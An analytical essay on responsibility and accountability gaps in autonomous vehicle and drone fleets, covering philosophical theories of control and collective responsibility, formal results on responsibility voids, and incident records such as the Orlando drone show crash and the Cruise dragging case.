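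A culpability gap, the kind Matthias described, arises when everyone involved has a good excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. One example is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis to a patient because it came from software. A remote assistant is in a similar position if she can't tell a firefighter why the car has rejected her advice.

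Public accountability is what officials owe to a forum such as a parliament. A gap in public accountability opens when the real decisions move to programmers and contractors whom the forum can't easily question. In some American states, for example, private contractors could not or would not explain errors in the systems they had built to allocate welfare benefits.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote certain shared goals. A gap arises when people don't realise they have this duty, or when they know they have it but lack the ability or will to act on it. The Melbourne drone pilot, who knew that nobody had measured the gusts at show height, is a good example of the second case.

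The recorded fleet failures mainly show gaps in public accountability and active responsibility. Months after the Wuhan outage, the public still hadn't received the promised explanation. Outsiders can't tell whether there was also a culpability gap, because that depends on the cause. Public accountability was better in San Francisco, where supervisors could question Waymo's staff in public, although the staff declined to answer some questions. There is also little sign of a culpability gap there. Waymo's managers could see that the power was out and could stop taking bookings, so they can't claim that they had no control. Whether they deserve blame for waiting until six o'clock is debatable.

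At point 3, all four gaps could open at once. The active gap opened first, when the city, the metro and the rescue service each approved a system without asking how it would behave alongside the others. If somebody had asked, the other three gaps might never have mattered.

### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, and few of them defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions that a system must meet to be under such control. They stress that having a person present is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but doesn't meaningfully control it.

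The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. A system can give right answers and still fail this condition. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

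Point 3 fails this test. The drones gathered over the largest crowd because a crowd usually shows where people need help. That night their own light was drawing the crowd, so they were following something like the snow. The buses responded to driving times and bids, and their rules did not account for the people at one point who had no bus.

The tracing condition requires that, for each action of the system, at least one person who designs or uses it understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits well but consider its use the army's responsibility. The commanders know that they will have to answer for its use but overestimate what it can do. No one person meets both requirements, even though nobody has lied or acted maliciously.

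A city could easily end up in this position. The engineer knows that a bus without a radio may duplicate another bus's trip, but assumes the city will plan for it. The emergency manager, who knows she will face the inquiry, assumes the buses always coordinate. A drill in which someone switches off one bus's radio would teach her what the engineer knows within an hour.

The conditions for meaningful control don't require anyone to steer. A system can meet them while it runs unsupervised, and designers can also change the system's surroundings, for instance by giving automated vehicles a separate lane. This suits fleets, whose staff can't watch every car. It also means that adding remote assistants doesn't by itself produce meaningful control.

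Both conditions are weak in that they leave a lot open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracking depends on whose reasons count, and that people can disagree about this. On the night of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars stopped at dark signals because the company wanted them to be cautious. They followed that reason closely but didn't respond at all to the fire department's wish for clear streets. The theory can't settle which reason should have prevailed, though applying it means someone has to ask before a blackout happens. A system can also meet both conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is to blame because of that control.

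### A gap in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the search for someone to blame distracts from the more useful task of looking for control gaps. An agent, such as an organisation or a machine, has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have. If the agent is a machine with no moral understanding, the standard is the moral control it should imitate.

On this view, a driver has a control gap if he exposes others to more risk than is morally acceptable. A drunk driver has one, but a sober, careful driver who hits someone because the sun is in her eyes does not, even if the accident is just as terrible. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, since people can forgive human weaknesses.

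Somebody has a duty to close each gap. For a machine, the duty falls on its enablers, who can meet it through better safety engineering, meaningful human control or social control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also mention giving machines moral agency, but a bus company can't do that now. In the flood, meeting the duty would mean letting a silent bus's claims expire, or giving someone the job of checking each pick-up point.

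A control gap in this sense and an operator's loss of control can each occur without the other. A drone that loses its link and flies home along a safe, empty route is out of its operator's control but may pose no unacceptable risk. Conversely, an operator may be able to see and command every car in a fleet whose rules are unfit for an earthquake. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give, as one example, an organisation that grows quickly but keeps an outdated management structure. Waymo's confirmation checks, left over from its early deployment, look like the same kind of problem.

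The great advantage of this approach is that it can be applied before anyone dies. The Wuhan outage injured no one, so there was no injury to assign blame for, but passengers sitting among lorries on a ring road were plainly at risk. The approach is weakest in its use of the phrase "morally acceptable", because somebody has to set the acceptable level, and the objection to leaving that to engineers applies here too. It also offers little to the dead man's family, who want to know who failed him. To answer them, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have to return to the enablers and trace blame. This is a limited weakness, because the person the family is looking for is often an enabler who neglected the duty to close a gap.

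### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is that people find someone to blame too easily. Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

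Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a likely example, the Uber test car that ran over a pedestrian while driving itself with a human operator on board. The car's sensing system had failed, but the legal process relied on a narrow idea of control and focused on the operator. Their tracking condition would widen the inquiry to the company and the regulators.

Experiments suggest that the public may share this tendency. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. The humans in these scenarios sat in the car, so the results may not apply to a remote operator in another country, whom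 the public never sees but who is very visible inside the company.

During a blackout, a remote assistant might have a queue of cars and about a minute for each. One car sends a request to check whether a junction is clear. She looks at a slightly old image and says yes, and the car moves into the path of an ambulance. The log records her name, her answer and the time, but probably not who decided how many assistants to employ or who kept the service open that afternoon.

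If assistants like her took longer over each answer, more cars would be stuck, and for longer. In the milder case of the earlier queue model, one-minute answers left 160 of the 800 cars standing for 4 minutes each. If all the assistants took two minutes, 480 cars would be standing for 24 minutes each, and some of those might be blocking ambulances too. The people who set the staffing and the size of the fleet have made it impossible for the assistants to be both quick and careful.

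Matthias's first premise helps protect the operator from unfair blame. Anyone who wants to blame her should first establish whether she had a current image, whether she could have told the car to wait, and whether her employer would have penalised her for doing so. The same questions apply to the remote assistant whose wrong information led a Waymo car past a stopped school bus. If the assistant had a clear view and didn't bother to look, she deserves some of the blame. Otherwise, her name in the log is a reason to find out who designed her job.

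## Decision procedures that leave nobody responsible

Matthias argues that nobody is responsible because nobody can predict the machine. Some decision procedures can leave nobody responsible for a bad result even when no machine is involved and every participant is a competent adult who knows and follows the rules.

### Many hands and no hands

In a large organisation, dozens of people contribute to a decision, so it is hard to tell who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and had chosen to do. For a bus fleet, that means examining the part each engineer and manager played, which is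 slow but may well identify someone responsible.

Sometimes no individual member is responsible for a group's decision. Philosophers call these cases responsibility voids, and *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) examines them. Its main example is a hiring committee, but a city could face the same problem. Suppose three officials vote on whether driverless buses may run in a flood. The rules require good brakes, working radios and current maps, and the officials decide each requirement by majority vote. One official doubts the brakes, another the radios and the third the maps. Each requirement passes two to one, so the buses go out, although all three officials think they should stay in the depot.

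The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that nobody on such a committee is responsible. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees disagreed in 2011. They argued that an official who wanted to stop the buses could have voted no on every item, including the two she had no doubts about. That would have been a better way to prevent the decision, and since nobody did it, all three are responsible. They added that cases where nobody is responsible require such restrictive conditions that they matter little. Duijf and Van De Putte agree that all three committee members are responsible, provided that tactical voting is acceptable, but prove that other procedures of the same general kind do leave nobody responsible.

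In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe a simpler void. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. Each picks one, and they miss each other. Neither could have done anything to make a meeting more likely, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting, even on a test that only requires people to do their best.

### Two keys and a president

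Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, use a stricter test. They represent a procedure as a tree. At each branching point, one or more agents choose an action, and their combined choices determine which branch follows. Every path ends in one of two outcomes, Yes or No. An agent is responsible for the final outcome if, at some point on the path taken, the agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did.

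One example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The president can prevent a launch by refusing to authorise it. If the president authorises it, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, the president and both officers are responsible, because each could have prevented it alone. If they are not launched, nobody is responsible, because the president could not have guaranteed that both officers would comply, and neither officer could have launched without the other. The procedure therefore has a responsibility gap if the country was under attack and the failure to respond was a disaster.

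Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure has no gap exactly when every path through the tree contains a point at which one agent alone could settle the matter either way. They call that agent a dictator at that point, and the procedure an elected dictatorship, because different paths can have different dictators. The easy half of the proof is that someone who could have secured either outcome could have prevented the one that happened, and is therefore responsible for it.

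The missile example shows why the other half holds. At the start, the president can guarantee that there is no launch but can't guarantee that there is one. Suppose the president uses this one-sided power to refuse. A person is responsible for the lack of a launch only if they could have guaranteed one. The president never could, and nobody else could while the president was able to refuse, so there is a responsibility gap.

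The same reasoning works for any tree. If nobody can guarantee an outcome at any point on a path with no dictator, nobody is responsible at the end of it. Otherwise, there is a first point where some agent can guarantee an outcome. That agent can't also guarantee the opposite outcome, so the process can continue from there to the guaranteed outcome without the agent ever gaining the power to guarantee the opposite. Nobody is then responsible for the result.

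A dictator in this sense need not give any orders. In another of the paper's examples, a dean can decide a question herself or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by majority. No committee member can guarantee an outcome, but the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides because she could have decided it herself. An emergency manager who is able to assign buses to pick-up points, but lets them hold an auction instead, is responsible for the result in the same way.

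### Three buses again

Suppose all the radios fail in the invented flood, so each of the three buses chooses one of the three pick-up points without knowing what the others will do. Only six of the 27 possible combinations send a bus to every point. No bus can guarantee that all three points are served, because the other two may go to the same place, so none of the buses is responsible when a point is missed.

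If each bus has no information about where the others are going, the looser test clears the buses as it does the two friends, because the chance that all three points get a bus is 2 in 9 whichever point a bus picks. But if bus B's software could have worked out that A would head for its nearest point, B had a better option than going there too.

Setting the order in which agents choose helps make someone responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, point out that road traffic law does this with give-way signs and priority rules, so that a particular driver is responsible after a collision. Suppose A chooses first, then B, then C, each knowing the earlier choices. If A and B pick different points, C can guarantee success, so C is responsible for any failure. But if B picks the same point as A, one point will go without a bus whatever C does. Nobody is responsible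 for that failure, because B could not have guaranteed success either, since C might have made a mistake.

A dispatcher who can impose an assignment closes the gap entirely, because she can make the plan succeed or fail on her own. The table applies Naumov and Tao's definition to the 21 combinations that miss at least one point, but it does not show how likely each one is.

| Who chooses | Failures for which nobody is responsible |
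|---|---|
| Three buses, each without knowing the others' choices | 21 of 21 |
| A, then B, then C, each knowing the earlier choices | 9 of 21 |
| A dispatcher assigns all three buses | 0 of 21 |
| The dispatcher assigns B and C but has no contact with A | 21 of 21 |
| The dispatcher can see where A is going, and then assigns B and C | 0 of 21 |

Losing the link to a single bus therefore reopens the whole gap. The dispatcher can still ruin the plan by sending B and C to the same point, but can no longer guarantee that it succeeds. She can close the gap again without commanding A, as long as she knows where it is going. She would know this under a fixed rule that a bus without a radio drives to point 1, provided she also knows that A's radio has failed.

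Responsibility also depends on how the failure is defined. If the failure is that some point got no bus, none of the three independent buses could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, so none is responsible. If the failure is that point 3 got no bus, each could have prevented it by going there, so all three are responsible. That result may surprise the family of the man who died at point 3, and blaming bus C would be unfair because it was picking people up at point 2.

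Braham and van Hees prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure with no dictator can avoid voids only if it lets responsibility fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. A city could fragment responsibility deliberately by giving each pick-up point to a different bus company, which would answer for that point alone. The city would not need a dispatcher, but the arrangement would be rigid. If one company's bus stalled in deep water, nobody else would have the job of going to its point.

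### A program in charge, or a person who can't see

Naumov and Tao's agents can be human or artificial. If the dispatcher is a program, the procedure counts as having no gap, even though nobody can sensibly blame the only responsible agent. Naumov and Tao distinguish gaps in the procedure itself from gaps that arise because the agent in charge lacks moral agency, which are closer to Matthias's worry. Their theorem covers only gaps in the procedure. Replacing three independent buses with one central program can therefore close a gap in the procedure but leave the kind of gap that worried Matthias.

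Jiang and Naumov (2025) suggest in a footnote to *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that responsibility for artificial agents should, for now, probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. If one company owns all three buses, this mostly solves the problem, because the company could have given them a common plan before the flood. If three companies own one bus each, the problem remains, because no company could have guaranteed success on its own.

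A dispatcher who controls the vehicles may still lack the information she needs to be responsible for the outcome. Suppose people are waiting at a place reached by a river road and a hill road, and the flood has closed one of them, but the dispatcher doesn't know which. In a sense she can guarantee success, since one of the two orders she can give will work, but it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for guessing wrong. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible only if she also knew which strategy would have prevented the outcome.

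With that requirement, the equivalence no longer holds. A procedure still has no gap if every path contains a point where one agent knows how to secure either outcome, but some procedures without such a point have no gap either. In the other direction, Naumov and Tao prove only that every path of a gap-free procedure has an agent who knows how to secure one outcome and has some way, perhaps without knowing it, to secure the other. The dispatcher with two roads meets this weaker condition, because she knows that sending no bus will fail and one of the roads would succeed, but her case still has a gap.

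The theorem is also limited to decisions with two outcomes. With three, one agent may be able to block any particular outcome without being able to force one, so there is neither a responsibility gap nor a dictator.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more sweeping claim comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint about systems in which people and artificial agents influence one another. It sets four conditions, or axioms, for dividing up responsibility:

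- Attributability: only agents whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability with which that agent could have predicted the outcome.
- Non-vacuity: at least one agent's share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The preprint proves that these axioms can't all hold if the system contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one machine, and the machines in the loop are autonomous enough. It measures a machine's autonomy by multiplying two fractions, one for how often the machine acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The value for the whole system is that of the least autonomous machine in the loop.

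A robotaxi and its remote assistant form a loop of two, since the car's request affects the answer and the answer affects the car's next request. If the two fractions were, for illustration, 0.8 and 0.9, the autonomy would be 0.72. According to the preprint, neither the car nor the assistant could then predict some outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, so each could bear at most 28 percent of the responsibility. Together they could bear at most 56 percent, leaving at least 44 percent that nobody bears.

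With n members in the loop, the shares can add up to 1 only if n × (1 − autonomy) is at least 1. Autonomy can therefore be at most 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two members, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The proof doesn't use the non-vacuity axiom. A longer loop makes it easier to assign all the responsibility, because each extra member can carry another share, whereas in Thompson's problem extra people make it harder.

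Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, each with five people and five artificial agents. Some responsibility was left over in every system above the threshold and in none below it. However, they calculated the leftover share with the formula they had just derived, so the test shows only internal consistency, as they acknowledge. Nobody has measured these autonomy values in a real fleet. The theorem also applies only to loops that include a person, so it does not cover three buses that negotiate among themselves while the operations centre is offline.

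### The assumptions behind the theorem

The preprint's conclusion depends mostly on its foreseeability axiom, which is hard to accept. If a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody on the way home, and does, then under this axiom he bears at most a thousandth of the responsibility, even though no machine or feedback loop is involved. The preprint's argument that responsibility can be fully assigned below the threshold relies on the claim that the agents' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. That claim is usually false for rare harms, which include most of those a fleet might cause in an emergency.

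The proof also concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. It leaves out the manager who decided how many assistants to employ and the engineer who designed the loop, although both affect what happens in practice. The preprint treats the system as fixed, so it does not analyze decisions about whether to build or deploy that system.

Shared liability avoids the contradiction, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm that it can't divide, so their shares don't have to add up to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga also concede that the contradiction disappears if the attributability axiom only requires the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They have proved that one way of dividing responsibility, into individual shares capped by what each agent could predict, fails for some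 systems. This result is much narrower than the impossibility theorem for "governing" groups of people and machines claimed in the preprint's subtitle.

### What a dispatcher costs

Naumov and Tao's theorem is better supported, but a city might reasonably decide to accept the gap. If a human dispatcher needs 30 seconds to assign each of 60 buses, the last one gets its order after half an hour, while an auction among the buses could finish in seconds. A dispatch program would be as fast as the auction, but nobody could blame the program. A dispatcher can also fail. If buses wait for orders that never arrive, no point gets a bus, whereas in the earlier flood two of the three points got one although bus A had no radio. The people at those two points would probably prefer their ride to a clearer account of who was responsible. Emergency services accept some of these drawbacks to maintain unity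 of command, but a fire crew that loses its radio can still use its own judgement.

The definition of responsibility is also open to objection. Under it, nobody is responsible for a unanimous vote in a simplified US Senate with two senators and a vice president who breaks ties. If either senator had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie, which the vice president might have broken either way. It is very hard to believe that two people who both vote for a law bear no responsibility for it.

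The test can also be too harsh. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry that could not have stopped in time. Under their definition, the uncle alone is responsible, because he could have prevented the collision by driving on. A robotaxi that braked correctly in front of such a lorry would also be solely responsible. The definition identifies who could have prevented an outcome, but not whether that agent deserves blame.

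Shared blame is common in law and in daily life, so victims may still have a remedy when a procedure leaves no single person responsible. The bus companies could jointly compensate the dead man's family. But before the flood, sharing responsibility may lead each company to rely on the others to check that every point has a bus. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and link it to the bystander effect, in which people who see something going wrong wait for someone else to act.

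Jiang and Naumov also propose a way to hold an individual responsible without giving anyone complete control. An agent has second-order responsibility for a failure if that agent could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for it. When bus B follows A to the same point, B has this kind of responsibility, because choosing another point would have left success or failure to C. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible for the failure if the organisers assigned one. Otherwise, the chair of the programme committee is responsible for the fact that nobody is.

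In sequential procedures where each agent acts once, somebody is provably always responsible at some level, although with n agents it may take n levels to find one. A city official who approves a bus auction with no dispatcher is in much the same position as the chair. She can't guarantee that a bus will reach point 3, but she can assign a named person to check whether one has.

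## Finding out afterwards who decided

An inquiry can make the person who issued a plan explain it only if it can identify that person. In the hypothetical flood, nobody could identify the official who gave the order because she used a shared account. Better records would have shown who she was, but they can't help when nobody decided on the plan, because there is no one to identify.

### What an investigator needs

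Suppose all the robotaxis in a district pull over at about six in the evening and one of them blocks an ambulance. To find out whose decision that was, an investigator needs six things.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The command | what somebody ordered, for which cars and until when | only its effect survives, a street full of parked cars |
| The sender | which account or program sent it | five people share the account |
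| What the system saw | the alerts, images and positions behind the decision | the company has overwritten the video |
| The software version | which rules turned the order into movements | an update replaced the rules the next morning |
| Synchronised clocks | what happened first | one clock runs slow |
| Who could have stepped in | who had the knowledge, the link and the authority | the staff list omits the broken link |

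Differences between the clocks used for logging are easy to overlook. If the company's server logs an order to pull over at 6:01:00 and a car logs its stop at 6:00:40, the car seems to have stopped by itself 20 seconds before the order. But if the car's clock is 30 seconds slow, it actually stopped at 6:01:10, ten seconds after the order. An investigator who trusted both clocks would blame the software for a stop that a manager ordered.

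A record of commands also doesn't show how the machine carried them out. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigated a drone that suddenly pitched down and crashed 19 minutes into a training flight at Aberporth. The manufacturer thought that a servo, one of the small motors that move the control surfaces, had probably failed. The drone had recorded the commands from the ground station and those its computer sent to the servos, but not the positions the servos reached.

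Data from the machine's sensors can also be wrong. In another AAIB case, one drone in a swarm of 540 climbed out of formation to 196 metres, cut its motors outside its geofence and fell into a hedge. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had made it register a descent, so it applied more thrust. Anyone who read only the drone's altitude estimate would have thought it was descending.

### Recorders that wait for a crash

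Most crash recorders save data only when something hits the car. Under UN Regulation 160, an ordinary car's event data recorder keeps about five seconds of speed, braking and similar data from before an impact. If the car stops in the middle of a junction, the recorder saves nothing unless another vehicle hits the car.

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while the driver looks away. These cars must also log, to the nearest second, when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, together with the software version, even if there is no collision. The log is mainly meant to show whether the person or the car was driving, which is of little use when nobody is aboard. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles add the requests that a car sends to a remote operator and the operator's replies. An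 investigator could use those entries to find out whether a stationary car had received an answer.

California, where Waymo runs its largest fleets, still ties its data-recording requirement to collisions. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a car to save at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before it hits a vehicle, person or object, in a form nobody can edit, and the company must keep the data for three years. The requirement comes from a 2012 state law, and the text of a 2024 bill on LegiScan still includes the 30-second minimum. The DMV kept the requirement in April 2026, when it made what a California State Assembly (2026) background paper calls the most significant update of the rules since 2018.

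Waymo's 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout would not have triggered this duty unless something hit the car. The rule also covers only the time before an impact. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her, so a recorder that met only the minimum could have missed the dragging, which mattered most. And the rule covers only sensor data, though a message from a remote assistant may be what shows who decided.

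Depending on their permit, companies must report vehicle immobilisations, and California's DMV can demand more information about risky behaviour and other issues, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy Duty Deployment* (2026). But the company writes the immobilisation report itself and can hand over only data it still has.

Companies evidently keep more data than the recorder rule requires. Waymo, for example, could not have counted its stops of two minutes or more without some record of when each car stopped and started again. A law requiring companies to preserve such records would therefore apply to data they already keep, at least for a while.

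### Remote ID and dispatch logs

Most drones in the United States have had to broadcast a radio signal called Remote ID since 2023. About once a second, the drone transmits an identifying number, the time, its position and speed, and the location of its control station or take-off point. Police nearby can pick up the signal, and the aviation authority can match the number to a registered owner.

The broadcast helps to find a hobbyist who flies over a wildfire. It is much less informative about a delivery fleet, because it leads only to an operations centre where twenty people work and several programs plan the flights. It contains neither the flight plan nor the name of whoever approved the plan. Nobody has to store the broadcast either, so if no receiver was in range at the time, the information is lost.

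Dispatch logs can supply some of the missing information. A robotaxi company's log should show when it stopped accepting bookings and which account was used to make the change. Emergency services also log their calls, and much of the public timeline of the San Francisco blackout comes from city records, including complaints to 311 and the mayor's text messages. These records show when the city asked for help, but only Waymo's could show who ordered the cars off the street.

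### The drone show in Orlando

Investigators traced a swarm's behaviour at a drone show in Orlando, Florida, to individual settings. On 21 December 2024 the company Sky Elements laid out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, on a small peninsula in Lake Eola. Some collided soon after take-off. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a hurried last few minutes before a drone show. About five drones did not accept the launch data. The team worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, and rebooted the whole fleet. Two drones still failed their checks, so the team took them out of the show. The others did not rise in even layers as planned, and they collided as they moved to the first picture.

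The errors were already in the settings. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the final report, somebody had entered a show centre about 5 metres from the right place, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The show's heading was also about 7 degrees off, and the misalignment brought the display some 18 metres closer to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 150 metres from the pivot by about that distance.

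When the team adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones applied the change. The other two may have been the pair that never flew, in which case this error did no harm. The geofence was also wrong. Twelve days earlier, the company had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot had not updated the laptop. The wider buffer presumably let a stray drone travel further before it shut down.

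The preliminary report also mentions that nobody had sent the drones the file containing the final flight paths. The news accounts of the final report leave this out, and WDBO attributes the wrong paths to the misplaced centre. Both may be true if the drones took off with paths calculated for another position. The difference matters for prevention because software can easily block a launch until every drone confirms that it has the file, but it can't easily detect that the centre isn't where the pilot meant to put it.

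No published account names the animation's designer. The Federal Aviation Administration had authorised the operation, presumably without seeing that evening's settings. The pilot in command was responsible for positioning the show, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was his failure to centre it over the launch site. Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to verify the settings, so in practice he was also the only one to approve them.

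The pilot also decided to continue the show after the collisions because he judged that pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air would be more dangerous. The remaining drones landed safely. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he lost control of 43 drones. That figure may count only the drones that people found afterwards, since five more probably sank in the lake.

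The pilot told investigators that 5 to 10 more minutes and another run through his checklist might have prevented the accident. He had flown about 300 shows, so inexperience doesn't explain much. Sky Elements has since allowed more time before each show, which suggests that its schedule contributed. Someone other than the pilot presumably set that schedule. The company accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots, independent verification and a signed checklist. After another accident, the signatures would show who had approved the settings.

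The final report appeared almost 21 months after the crash. By then the boy's mother had sued the company and the city, and the parties had reached a confidential settlement that still needed a judge's approval. Without the NTSB, the public might never have learned about the laptop.

### Facts that stayed with the company

Cruise had plenty of data about its crash of 2 October 2023. By the time it met officials the next day, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a woman, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm the company hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives tried to play the full video in several meetings, but a poor internet connection hampered them, and they did not mention the dragging aloud.

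The California DMV said it had seen only the part of the video up to the car's first stop, had heard about the rest from another agency, and had received the complete video ten days after the meeting. Cruise maintained it had shown everything. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000 for that.

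A better recorder would have changed nothing here, because the regulators had no copy of the data and relied on the company to point out the worst ten seconds or so.

In January 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret after someone requested the application under the state's public records law. Those parts included how its cars handle certain emergencies and how it analyses crashes. Waymo argued that they were trade secrets, and that releasing them would deter other companies from developing the technology in California. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the following month.

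The argument has some merit, because a rival could learn a lot from a company's emergency procedures, and the DMV had the full document, so only the public was kept from seeing it. It is harder to defend Waymo's refusal to tell its regulator, the utilities commission, how many cars got stuck in the blackout. San Francisco's supervisors had a count within two months, apparently without much harm to Waymo's business. A sensible compromise would give regulators the raw data in confidence and require them to publish the totals. Regulators can withhold facts too, though. As of late July, the authorities in Wuhan had still not published their findings.

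### Signed commands and named agents

A digital signature can link an order to the person who approved it. An official holds a secret key, a very long number stored on a card or phone. Software combines the key with the exact text of her order, such as "Order 112, 6 p.m.: all vehicles leave this district until 8 p.m.", to produce a second number, the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her secret key produced this signature for this text. If someone changes 8 p.m. to 9 p.m., the check fails. The order number and time prevent an attacker from recording a genuine order and reusing it later.

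Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, well within the two minutes California allows for an emergency geofence, and would supply the proof of identity that the state's law lacks. But a signature only identifies the key that was used, so a card shared by a whole office is no better than a shared account. If a card is lost, as can happen in a flood, a company could accept an unsigned order by telephone and mark it as unsigned in the log, at some risk of obeying a hoax call.

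The log also needs protection from tampering and loss. Software can add a short fingerprint, or hash, to each entry, computed from the entry before it, so that changing one entry invalidates all the later fingerprints. A company with the only copy could recompute the whole chain, but the change would be detectable if the company had sent the latest fingerprint to a regulator every hour. A common type of fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the cars' trips, so trade secrets are no reason to refuse to send it. Fingerprints can't restore a log lost in a flooded server, so somebody also has to keep a full copy in another city.

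When a program gives the order, an investigator may not know whom to question. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, just as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) adds a verifiable record of who authorized a software agent and what it was authorized to do.

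In the flood, such records might show that dispatch program 7 sent the buses under a permission that a named manager granted in spring for evacuations. That would save weeks of searching, but it would not settle whether she issued the plan, which depends on what she could foresee when she gave the permission. If program 7 had passed work to other programs, each would have needed an identifier and a recorded permission, or investigators could not trace the decision past the first program without them.

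### A recorder that never stops

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which continuously stores sensor data and the machine's relevant internal state. It would record data from stoppages as well as crashes.

Storage is the main practical difficulty. For example, ten cameras on one car, each producing 10 megabits a second, generate about a terabyte of video a day, or 3,000 terabytes a day for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A log of decisions, messages and positions at 10 kilobytes a second takes up less than one gigabyte per car a day. A company could therefore keep the log for months and save video only around collisions and stops of more than two minutes.

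Continuous recording also creates a detailed history of where passengers went and who walked past the cars. Limiting the video reduces that problem, but location data alone can reveal that a passenger visited a clinic. Rules about who may access the recordings, and for what purpose, matter as much as the recorder itself.

Independent investigators are the obvious people to examine the recorded data. In Orlando, the NTSB's own laboratory analysed the drones' memory cards. But Sky Elements had collected 42 of the 43 drones that the investigators received, the company supplied the early finding about the 7-degree rotation, and nobody from the NTSB travelled to the scene. In the AAIB's case of the drone in the hedge, the operator, the software developers and the manufacturer worked out the cause between them. Investigators can hardly avoid relying on the people who understand the machine, but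 with the raw data they can check what those people tell them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame. The NTSB works on the same principle, and courts have their own rules about using its conclusions. This frustrates anyone who wants to know who was at fault, but a pilot may speak more frankly to an investigator who isn't trying to convict him.

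### Running the evening again

If the log holds everything the system received, and the company has kept the version of the software that was running, engineers can replay an event and change one thing at a time. For the Orlando show, they could correct the centre and leave the heading wrong, then do the reverse. If the collisions disappear only when the centre is right, the wrong centre caused them. The heading and the geofence probably had more to do with how close the falling drones came to the audience.

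Show drones suit this method because they follow fixed paths and do not react to one another. City traffic is harder to replay because people react to what happens around them. Anyone replaying the San Francisco blackout with bookings suspended at 3 p.m. would have to guess how stranded passengers and other drivers would have behaved. The guess might be good for the first few minutes, but by the third hour the simulated streets would look little like the recorded ones.

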